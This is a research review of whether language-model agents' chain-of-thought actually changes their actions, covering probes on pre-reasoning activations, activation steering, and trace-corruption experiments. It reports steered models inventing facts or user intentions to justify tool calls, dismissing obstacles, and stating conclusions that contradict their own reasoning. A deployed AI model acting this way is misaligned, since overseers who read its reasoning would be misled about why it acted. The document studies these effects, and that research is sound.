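# Prompt Anchoring and Reasoning Revision in Language-Model Agents: When Chain-of-Thought Changes a Decision

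## How an agent gets from prompt to action, and when a decision counts as made

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model gets a request and a list of tools (a calendar, a web browser, a command line), and its output can include a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses what to do next. Most current agents also write out some reasoning before they act. Developers pay for that text, and people who oversee agents read it to learn why an agent acted as it did, so it matters to both groups whether the reasoning affects the choice.

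The evidence on when an agent makes a decision seems to conflict. In some experiments, researchers can predict the action before the model writes any reasoning, while in others, changing the reasoning changes the action. Both can be true of the same model on the same request, and explaining why requires a few terms and one formula.

### The agent loop

Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples with intermediate steps before a question, and large models then wrote their own steps before answering. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but it helped very little or did slight harm on problems that need a single operation. When the models wrote the steps after the answer, accuracy was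 about the same as with no steps, so the steps had to come first to help.

Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to agents by interleaving reasoning with actions. It treated a thought as a kind of action that adds text to what the model reads next but doesn't change the outside world, so a thought can matter only through a later action. Thoughts gave the agent a place to note what it had observed. In one household text game, an agent without them failed to register that the basin in front of it held no pepper shaker, and kept trying to act as if it did.

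The prompt is everything in the model's context before the current reasoning begins, including instructions, the request, tool descriptions, earlier steps and tool outputs. The reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, is the text the model writes between the prompt and its action. The action may be a tool call, a command, a move, a refusal or a reply. In each turn, the agent reads the prompt, writes a trace, acts and receives a result, which is added to the prompt for the next turn.

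*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an agent can act on a prompt x. It can first sample a reasoning trace r given x, then sample an action a given both x and r. Or it can skip the trace and sample a given x alone, in which case a is the direct decision.

In a long task, a direct decision made with no new reasoning at the fifth step can still draw on reasoning from the second, because the current prompt may include earlier traces. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, requires developers to return the model's reasoning with each tool result, and Anthropic describes the same practice for conversations of several turns.

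### Sampling, and switching the reasoning off

Two runs from an identical prompt can end differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One early draw can change the rest of the trace. Wei and colleagues removed most of this variation by always taking the most likely token, but sampling can improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Yao and colleagues raised accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4% by drawing 21 traces per question and taking the majority answer. Outside researchers often can't choose between the two methods. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for example, tells developers to remove the settings that control randomness whenever reasoning is on, so researchers have to run such an agent many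 times to learn what it tends to do.

Many models can run with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 accept a request to disable reasoning, except at the highest effort settings, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. People outside these companies therefore can't use the official setting to observe several of the strongest models deciding without reasoning. They also can't read Claude's reasoning trace, because Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model.

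A prompt can also make a reasoning model skip its long thinking stage. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes such a prompt and reports that the shortened runs match or beat full ones when the model gets many attempts and only one has to succeed. However, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) examined Qwen3, a family of models with thinking and non-thinking modes, and found tokens typical of reflection in the non-thinking output. If a model deliberates in its reply before it commits to a decision, the experimenter has moved the reasoning into the reply and has not measured a direct decision.

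### The two links

By 2023 researchers had begun to ask whether the text a model writes before its answer had anything to do with that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Turpin and colleagues from the same year, in which examples in the prompt biased the model toward a certain answer. The model gave that answer, and its reasoning explained the choice without mentioning the examples. But a reasoning trace that omits the real reason for its conclusion can still be what leads the model to the answer.

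Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, and asked for the answer immediately. They also inserted a mistaken sentence into the trace and let the model continue from there. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The accuracy gained from reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended on the trace. On the logic questions of LogiQA, reasoning raised the score by only about one point, yet cutting the trace changed answers more often than on any other set except AQuA.

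One formula holds these cases together:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The right side multiplies the probability of each trace r the model might write on prompt x by the probability of action a given that prompt and trace, then adds up the results. The left side is how often an observer would see action a over many runs with reasoning on. The direct decision is a separate quantity, the probability of action a given x and an empty trace.

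The first factor, p(r|x), links the prompt to the reasoning and describes how widely the traces vary, especially in their conclusions. The second, p(a|x,r), links the reasoning to the action and describes how strongly the action follows the trace. Lanham and colleagues tested the second link by truncating and corrupting traces. Turpin's result bears mainly on the first, because something in the prompt biased the conclusion and the trace didn't mention it.

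Prompt anchoring means that the prompt largely fixes the action, so reasoning seldom leads to a different one. (*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) measures a different phenomenon, numerical anchoring bias, by checking whether an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine's 114, shifts a model's estimate of a pelican's weight.) Under the formula, prompt anchoring can happen in two ways. The second link, from trace to action, may be weak, so that the agent does the same thing whatever it has written. Or the second link may be strong while the first, from prompt to trace, is narrow. The action then follows the trace closely, but the prompt produces traces that nearly all reach the same conclusion. In this second case the prompt affects the action through the trace, which is mediation, and a trace that reached a different conclusion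 would have led to a different action.

The links can also change separately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B on addition problems, giving the model at each stage traces written at the other stages. Given traces from the same source, all three scored about equally well. Traces from the final stage raised accuracy for all three. Later training had improved the traces the model wrote, with little sign that it had changed how well the model used the traces it was given.

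### Three senses of "already decided"

In the weakest sense, an action can count as already decided if an observer can predict it from the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for 17 × 24, anyone with a calculator can predict that a competent model will eventually reply 408, but this doesn't show how the model gets to that answer.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes how each digit of a product depends on the columns to its right. To get a digit, you add the products of the digit pairs that belong to its column, then add the carry from the column before. For 17 × 24, the units column gives 7 × 4 = 28, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 2. The tens column gives 7 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 18, and adding the carry makes 20, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 2. The hundreds column gives 1 × 2 = 2, and adding the carry makes 4. A model that answers at once from left to right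 has to produce the 4 first, although it depends on both carries. A model that works in written steps can write down each partial result and read it back.

Whether a model needs written steps depends on the model and the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer without them. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right, but almost none of the problems that nest five to seven arithmetic operations, even though the prompt determines the answer in both cases. So a strong current model can probably answer 17 × 24 directly, while a small one may not be able to. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shows a similar contrast between subjects. With written steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K, but it scored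 90.5% on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge with or without them.

A second sense is that the answer is present in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. If a probe could read "408" before any steps appear, that would be stronger evidence than predicting the answer from outside, but it would not show that the model goes on to use that information. Dalton could read the carries of an addition from Olmo's activations at the last token of the prompt. He then tried to alter the carries internally, on problems where a changed carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The most successful method produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases at the earliest training stage and 12.5% at the last. This does not show that the model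 uses the carries he read, but it does not rule that out either, because, as Dalton acknowledges, the method may have missed the place where the model keeps them.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives a cleaner example. Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the capital of the country containing a given city, so it had to work out the country without writing it. A probe at the last token of the prompt could identify the country with an accuracy between 0.92 and 1.00, yet replacing the model's entire internal state at that token with the state from another question did not change the answer. At an earlier position, replacing only the part of the state that encoded the country did change the answer, so the model used the information there but not at the last token.

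Probes can also mislead in other ways. Merin found that an irrelevant number or a colour word in the question leaves a trace in the activations where the answer begins, so a probe that seems to read a computed result may be detecting copies of the inputs. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, since ordinary probes missed digits shown to be present about half the time or more, even after training on 45,000 questions.

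In the third sense, a decision is already made if the model takes the same action whatever it writes in the trace. Only interventions on the trace can establish this, and they show the opposite for small models doing arithmetic. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) took problems that three such models had solved and corrupted the numbers in their traces. Accuracy was 54 to 92 percentage points higher when the correct answer was left intact among the corrupted numbers than when it was corrupted too. In ordinary runs, even wrong final answers matched the last number in the trace between 90.5% and 95.7% of the time. A sum can therefore be decided in the first sense, because the question fixes the correct answer, but not in the third, because the model usually gives the last number in its trace.

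### How often two runs disagree anyway

Most agent requests are more ambiguous than a multiplication problem. Suppose a user tells a calendar assistant to "cancel my 3 pm", and the calendar shows two meetings at that hour. When the agent decides directly, without reasoning first, it cancels one of the meetings in 80% of runs and asks which one the user meant in the other 20%.

Two direct runs of this agent, with no reasoning in either, differ 32% of the time, because the probability that one cancels and the other asks is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2. An experimenter might test whether reasoning changes the decision by running the agent once with reasoning and once without, repeating this for many requests, and counting how often the two actions differ. That count has to be compared with the 32% baseline.

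If the agent still cancels in 80% of runs with reasoning on, a direct run and a reasoned run differ 32% of the time, exactly as often as two direct runs do, so reasoning has not changed the decision overall. If the agent instead cancels in 10% of runs with reasoning on and asks in 90%, reasoning has revised the decision, because asking was unlikely as a direct decision and has become likely.

| Split with reasoning on (cancel / ask) | Direct and reasoned run differ | Change in the chance of asking |
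|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 32% | none |
| 10 / 90 | 74% | up 70 points |
| 100 / 0 | 20% | down 20 points |

The last row shows how far the raw count of disagreements can mislead. Reasoning has stopped the agent from asking at all, which is a real change in behaviour, yet disagreement has fallen below the baseline because the runs with reasoning no longer vary. We need to compare the splits in the two modes, which takes repeated runs in each. For an 80% rate, the standard error is about nine percentage points with twenty runs and four with a hundred.

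Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring how often their answers changed between no reasoning trace and a full one. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight question sets, and on addition problems answers changed less often as the sums got easier. This ordering is informative because it fits the idea that a model relies on its trace when it can't solve the problem without one. The percentages are raw rates, however, so they combine revision with ordinary variation among sampled traces.

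Even a proper comparison of outcomes with and without reasoning may not show whether an agent's action depends on its reasoning trace. Consider the agent that cancels a meeting in 80% of runs with or without reasoning. It might conclude in 80% of its traces that the user obviously means the weekly call, conclude in the other 20% that the request is unclear, and always act on its conclusion. Or the trace might have no effect, and the agent would cancel in 80% of runs whatever the trace contained. Rerunning the agent from the prompt, which is how one estimates the read-time share (the part of the variation in outcomes already fixed before any reasoning), gives the same figures in both cases. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to supply a trace ending in the conclusion that the request is unclear. An agent that acts on its trace will then ask for clarification every time, while one that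 the trace doesn't affect will still cancel a meeting in 80% of runs.

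## Reading and altering a tool-call decision before the reasoning starts

A model's choice between calling a tool and replying in words is convenient to study because it has two outcomes and the software around the model records which one occurred. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this choice from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. They then tried to change the choice by altering the activations. Both the prediction and the alteration worked in many cases, and the researchers concluded that reasoning models can encode an action choice before they start reasoning in text.

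Their evidence is weaker than it first looks, because they did not check how well the prompt's text alone predicts the decision, and they altered the activations during the reasoning as well as before it.

### How the probes work

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. The first set, When2Call, pairs each request with a list of tools, which may be empty. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of cases. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that its tools can't help. The team built the second set from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by combining simple requests that an available tool can fulfil with requests that no available tool fits.

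They ran each model with reasoning on and recorded whether it called a tool. They also saved its activations at nine positions, from the last one before the reasoning to the first token after it. At a given layer and position, the activations form a long list of numbers, x. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of a tool call:

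$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A value of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction that the model will call a tool. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position and scored each one on requests held out from its training.

Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC fell about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning agreed with the prediction made at its end in over 80% of cases, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a similar curve but less agreement between early and late predictions. (Other researchers have trained probes of this kind to predict refusals.)

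Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip may reflect uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It could also arise because each probe reads the activations at only one token. A token near the start of the trace, where a model is often just restating the request, may carry less information about the coming action. The model could still get that information from earlier tokens. The high score at the end is not very informative either, because by then the model has usually stated its next action in the trace.

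### What a high AUROC leaves open

A probe can have a high AUROC when many of the decisions are easy to predict, even if it is useless on the rest. Suppose a model calls a tool on 50 of 100 requests. Sixty of the requests are obvious, and the probe correctly gives the tool cases among them its highest scores and the no-tool cases its lowest. The other 40 are ambiguous and evenly split between calls and replies, and the probe's scores for them are random values in between. AUROC compares every tool case with every no-tool case, which makes 2,500 pairs. The probe can misrank only the 400 pairs where both requests are ambiguous, and it ranks half of those correctly, so its AUROC is 2,300/2,500, or 0.92. Its prediction is correct for 80 of the 100 requests.

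These invented figures are close to the low end of what Esakkiraja and colleagues found. Their results are therefore compatible with a model that has settled the easy requests before reasoning but left up to two-fifths of all requests undecided. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, just under a third could be undecided. They do not report separate scores for hard requests, so we can't tell how many requests the models actually leave undecided.

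Even on the easy requests, the probe may be detecting what the prompt is about. To help check this, the experimenter can train a text baseline, a second classifier that uses the words of the prompt but not the language model, and measure how much better the probe does. A common baseline, TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts and word pairs alone reached an AUROC of about 0.90 at identifying toxic text, so a probe with that score would show little about the model. For sentiment, they reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 using activations, because phrases such as "not bad" mislead a classifier that only counts words.

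Esakkiraja and colleagues reported no text baseline, and one would probably have scored well on their requests. When a prompt lists no tools, the text alone is enough to predict that the model won't call one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a text baseline on BFCL, but for which tool a model chooses rather than whether it calls one. A small text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool 75% of the time. Of the readings from Gemma, Llama and Qwen activations, only Llama's did better.

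If a text baseline did match the probe, the probe wouldn't be evidence that the model had decided before reasoning, because a supervised probe can use any feature that correlates with its labels. The model might still have decided that early, since it may settle an obvious request at once. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) notes that general-purpose tools for describing activations, which are not trained on the particular decision, mostly fail to find early commitments that supervised probes detect.

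Another problem with using these probes to measure revision is that their labels record what the model did after reasoning. Suppose a model would call the nearest available tool if it had to act immediately, but always rejects that tool after reasoning because it doesn't fit. A probe could learn that such prompts end in no call. Its early prediction would then match the late one on every request, even though the reasoning had revised every decision. When the early and late predictions differed, as they did in up to a fifth of cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have been wrong.

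The direct test is to make the model choose before it reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this with EF-32B, a model that forecasts events. On 67% of the test questions, the model's immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. This figure compares answers the model actually gave, so a probe's errors don't affect it, but some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs.

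### How steering works, and how often it changed the action

Steering can test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations at the last position before reasoning over all the cases where the model went on to call a tool, and did the same for the cases where it did not. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

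$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}$$

While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. With α = 1, the addition would move the average no-tool activation exactly onto the average tool activation. Esakkiraja and colleagues used much larger strengths of 4, 8 and 12. For GLM on BFCL, where the activations were far larger, they used 10, 20 and 30.

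They tested each direction on 100 requests not used to train the probes or compute the vector. They tried to add calls on requests where the unsteered model had not called a tool, and to remove calls on requests where it had. The table gives the share of requests where the action changed. GLM had no mode without reasoning in their set-up.

| Model and benchmark | Direction | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | Strongest, reasoning off |
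|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Add calls | 16% | 38% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Remove calls | 10% | 26% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Add calls | 11% | 32% | 53% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Remove calls | 6% | 12% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Add calls | 3% | 13% | 21% | n/a |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Remove calls | 10% | 9% | 11% | n/a |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Add calls | 29% | 52% | 79% | n/a |
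| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Remove calls | 9% | 27% | 58% | n/a |

The effect varied a great deal. GLM changed its action on 79% of requests in one condition, but on When2Call the attempt to remove its tool calls had almost the same small effect at every strength. (The 49% for Qwen3-4B may be slightly too high, since a separate count in the paper gives 45 changed actions out of 100.)

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed none of the actions in any model or benchmark. So the flips depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. The control also suggests that sampling alone rarely changed the action on these requests, since otherwise some control runs would have ended differently from the unsteered ones.

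Steering worked best on requests that the model reasoned about at length when unsteered. In all eight rows of the table, the requests that flipped under the strongest push had longer unsteered traces on average than those that didn't, although the difference was tiny for GLM on BFCL with added calls. When Qwen3-4B was steered toward calls on When2Call, the averages were 420 tokens for requests that flipped and 158 for those that didn't. One explanation is that the vector mostly changed decisions that were hard for the model.

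### The reasoning under steering

Esakkiraja and colleagues also had two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with the unsteered one and place it in one of six categories:

- In seamless divergence, the response argues fluently for a different action, with no visible conflict.
- Confabulated support means that it invents facts, default values or user intentions to justify what it does.
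- A response that acknowledges an obstacle, such as a tool that doesn't fit, and then dismisses it on weak grounds counts as constraint override.
- Inflated deliberation is much more hedging and re-evaluation than before.
- Decision instability means that the response argues for one action and then changes direction.
- The last category is no meaningful difference.

The categories of flips depended on the direction of steering. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category for 58 of the 62 flips, putting 53 under confabulated support and 5 under constraint override. When steering stopped Qwen3-4B from calling a tool, they agreed on 27 flips, of which 18 were inflated deliberation and 7 were seamless divergence. With GLM on BFCL, most of the flips away from a tool call that the judges agreed on were instability. The judges disagreed on between 7% and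 38% of responses, depending on the condition, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

In one example, a user tells the assistant to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the playback volume. Before the reasoning started, the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the tool can't play music and told the user so. With α = 12, the model again wrote in its trace that the tool only adjusts volume, but then suggested that the user might want the song played through this function. It concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100 and called the tool with that value.

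Steering in the other direction could make the model too cautious. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model ran the search. The steered model produced a trace almost three times as long, which cited the example "New York, NY" from the tool's documentation and flagged the missing state. The model then asked the user for the state. On a weather request for Quintana Roo, steering more than tripled the length of the trace and raised similar issues about states and cities, but the model still made the same call.

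Esakkiraja and colleagues describe such traces as rationalisations of a change that the steering had forced. They may be, but the Baby Shark trace also reads like ordinary bad reasoning followed by the action it supports. The result would look the same if the vector had made the model more inclined to write sentences in favour of using the tool, and the model had then acted on them.

### Why the flips do not isolate an earlier decision

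Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. In a 700-token trace, they applied it about 700 more times after the model had supposedly made its decision. This could have changed an existing decision, shifted the reasoning a little at each sentence, or favoured the tokens that begin a tool call. Steering of this kind can therefore act on either or both of the two links, changing which trace the model writes or how it acts on a given trace. The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these effects.

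The results with reasoning off suggest that the trace affects the action. If the reasoning only justified a decision that the prompt had already fixed, steering should work about as well without it. But in all four comparisons for Qwen3-4B, the strongest steering changed more actions with reasoning on, and in three of them it changed roughly twice as many or more. Reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on, so this doesn't prove that the arguments in the trace made the difference, but it does mean that the action could still be influenced while the model was reasoning.

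Two experiments that Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report could narrow this down. They could add the vector only at the last position before the reasoning and let the model continue without further steering. Or they could give the unsteered model a trace written under steering, such as the one about the volume control. If the unsteered model then called the tool, the trace would be enough to explain the flip.

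### Changing one position when there is no reasoning

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, made a much more precise change, but only to direct decisions. They ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, so the first token of its output showed whether it was calling a tool. They then built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, keeping only pairs where the model called the tool for one verb (such as "write") and replied in text for the other (such as "discuss").

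They computed a mean-difference vector from 300 of the pairs, at the last token of the prompt in layer 24. On the other 200, they added or subtracted this vector only at that token and layer, with a strength of 1. Adding it made the model call the tool on every "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write"-type request. The same direction, rescaled for each task, also switched every decision in tests with web search, database queries and email, while a random vector of the same size switched none.

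The effect was smaller but still clear in telecom-support conversations from the agent benchmark τ²-Bench, with up to 43 tools and more than 15,000 tokens of context. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it created calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these decisions, respectively.

Gong and colleagues also traced the source of the tendency to call a tool. On neutral coding requests, the model gave a tool call an average probability of 0.85. The main cause was the part of the prompt that explains how to format a call. Without it, the probability was practically zero, even though the prompt still listed the tool. With the full prompt, a verb like "discuss" in the request reduced the probability to 0.004. So when Qwen3-8B writes no reasoning, the formatting instructions and one word of the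 request can largely determine what it does.

These edits are better evidence of a decision at the end of the prompt than the flips in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, because they aren't applied to any later tokens. But with reasoning off, the decision has to be present in the activations at the last prompt token, because the model uses them to produce its first output token, which in this set-up is the decision. With reasoning on, the same activations only need to produce the first word of a trace, and a model could begin "Okay, the user wants" without leaning for or against a tool. An AUROC above 0.90 is therefore more surprising with reasoning on than with it off. Because the single-position edits were made with reasoning off, they also can't show whether reasoning would have reversed the change.

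### Answers that a model can give without reasoning but will revise

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions, using five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models write out their steps when prompted but lack the special training of reasoning models. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, an action was socially acceptable, a statement about sports was plausible, or a conclusion followed from a short logic puzzle. The probe measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reasoning lined up with the difference between the average "yes" and "no" activations.

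How well it worked depended on the task. AUROC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social judgements, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles. Written steps also helped most on the puzzles, which fits the idea that the models worked out those answers as they wrote. But the pattern isn't perfect across models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the puzzles, going from 65.4% to 89.6% correct, yet it also had the highest AUROC on them.

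Cox and colleagues then altered the reasoning itself, using 50 questions per model and task that the model had answered correctly. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Replacing it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer changed answers more often. On the anachronisms task, this wrong reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of answers, depending on the model.

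The task with almost perfect probes was also the one where a different trace most often changed the answer. A model that reads about someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima probably doesn't need to reason to see the problem, and its own reasoning will nearly always agree with its first answer. But the answer still depends fairly strongly on the reasoning, since the models followed a misleading trace more than half the time. These questions therefore show little revision but a good deal of mediation, which a probe applied before the reasoning can't detect.

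The steering results are harder to interpret. Pushing along the probe's direction changed answers more often than pushing equally hard in a random perpendicular direction, and the difference was greatest for the two largest models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases, while the later version says only that it often did. The random pushes also had a considerable effect, particularly in small models. A model too disrupted to reason will guess, and guessing on a yes-or-no question changes the answer half the time.

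Steered models sometimes invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and argued correctly from it. In other cases they stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one trace, the model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. A judge model found that the conclusion didn't follow from the stated reasoning in 148 of 200 sampled traces where steering had made the answer wrong. If the vector had worked only by changing the reasoning, the conclusions should have followed from that reasoning more often.

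That result may not show that the prompt can affect the answer without going through the trace. Cox and colleagues applied the vector at every token after the prompt, including the tokens that state the answer, so, as they acknowledge, it may have pushed the model directly toward "yes" or "no" at the end. They leave the obvious test, which is to stop steering before the answer, for future work.

They also tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. AUROC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms and considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the random directions, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on what they write. They tested only one reasoning model, and another steering method might have worked, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about instruction-tuned models hold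 for reasoning models. Activation edits have also failed to control an agent's moves in a grid world, so good probe scores don't guarantee that steering can control the action.

### Needing a tool and deciding to call one

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report probe scores similar to those of Esakkiraja and colleagues, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six Qwen3 and Llama models. But their probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, and a model may need a tool without calling one. They had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. The probe then predicted this label from the activations at the end of the prompt.

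*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares when models need a tool with when they call one. It counts a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic problems, four models either called a calculator they didn't need or failed to call one they needed in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Qwen3-8B mostly called it too often, and Llama-3.2-3B too rarely. Probes could often predict both the need and the call, but in the late layers, at the last token, the two probes used almost perpendicular directions, so an observer who read one would learn very little about the other.

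The wording of the prompts in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, When2Tool, may also reveal whether a tool is needed. An easy arithmetic task is 20 + 20, while a hard one involves numbers in the trillions. The hard knowledge questions concern fictional people and events that no model could have learned about. A classifier that counted digits or looked for unfamiliar names might do well on these tasks. Sun and colleagues' main probe did somewhat better at one comparable setting than a second probe trained only on difficulty labels, but they say this does not rule out surface cues. On six sets of ordinary search questions, AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.84 even with a newly trained probe.

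They also tested whether reasoning improves the decision by telling models to consider, before acting, whether they needed a tool. This reduced unnecessary calls on easy tasks, but also useful calls on hard ones. Accuracy fell sharply for the Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one, because the models wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Reasoning changed what these agents did, but in an unusual way, since their actions contradicted the conclusions of their reasoning.

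Sun and colleagues proposed skipping the reasoning and using the probe instead. If the probe predicts that the model can manage alone, the software starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it starts the response with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model then continues from that sentence. With Qwen3-4B, this reduced the average number of calls per task from 0.94 to 0.58, while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%.

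The inserted sentence is in effect a one-line reasoning trace that the model did not write, although the researchers present the method as an alternative to reasoning. The method can work only if the action follows the text, so it is evidence of a strong link from reasoning to action in the Qwen models. As the researchers adjusted the probe's threshold to favour direct answers, total calls by Qwen3-4B on the 2,250 test tasks fell from 2,216 to 657. The link was much weaker in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, whose calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804 because its actions often did not follow the sentence.

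### A decision that forms late in the reasoning

The clearest evidence against an early decision comes from a task without tools. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B part of a synthetic group conversation and asked it to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right at only about 13% of the decision points, such as after someone had stated a wrong fact.

Turning reasoning on changed many of the model's decisions about whether to speak, but the results were mixed. With reasoning off, the model interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning on, it interrupted at only 23.2% of the former but missed 57.9% of the latter.

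Mendi and Bent then trained probes to predict the decision the model reached with reasoning on. At the last position before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a TF-IDF classifier that used only the conversation. The margins of error overlap, so the activations predicted the decision little better than the words of the prompt. AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

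Some of that jump may come from the probe picking up the conclusion stated in the trace, but that doesn't affect the low scores at the earlier points. The activations did contain some information about the situation before the reasoning. A probe choosing among five kinds of gap in the conversation, such as a factual error or an undefined term, averaged 50.6% accuracy across them, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, average accuracy had fallen to 33.5%. The model seems to represent the kind of conversation before it settles on an action.

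The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to output its decision immediately. With reasoning off, a probe at the end of this copy's prompt had an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 for the text baseline. This shows that their probes can find an early decision when there is one. The result doesn't describe the original model with reasoning off, which almost always speaks. A high score is also expected here because, as with Gong and colleagues' direct decisions, the next token is the decision itself.

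The difference from the tool-call results may be partly due to the task. The list of available tools often settles whether a call makes sense, while deciding when to join a conversation takes more judgement. But the controls also differed. Mendi and Bent found that when their data mixed examples from different sources, probes could score well by telling the sources apart. They therefore trained and tested within one kind of situation at a time, and chose each probe's layer without looking at the test examples. The BFCL set that Esakkiraja and colleagues used mixes sources in this way, because the requests that call for a tool come from one part of the leaderboard and the rest come from another. Without a text baseline, it is hard to know how much of their AUROC comes from telling the sources apart.

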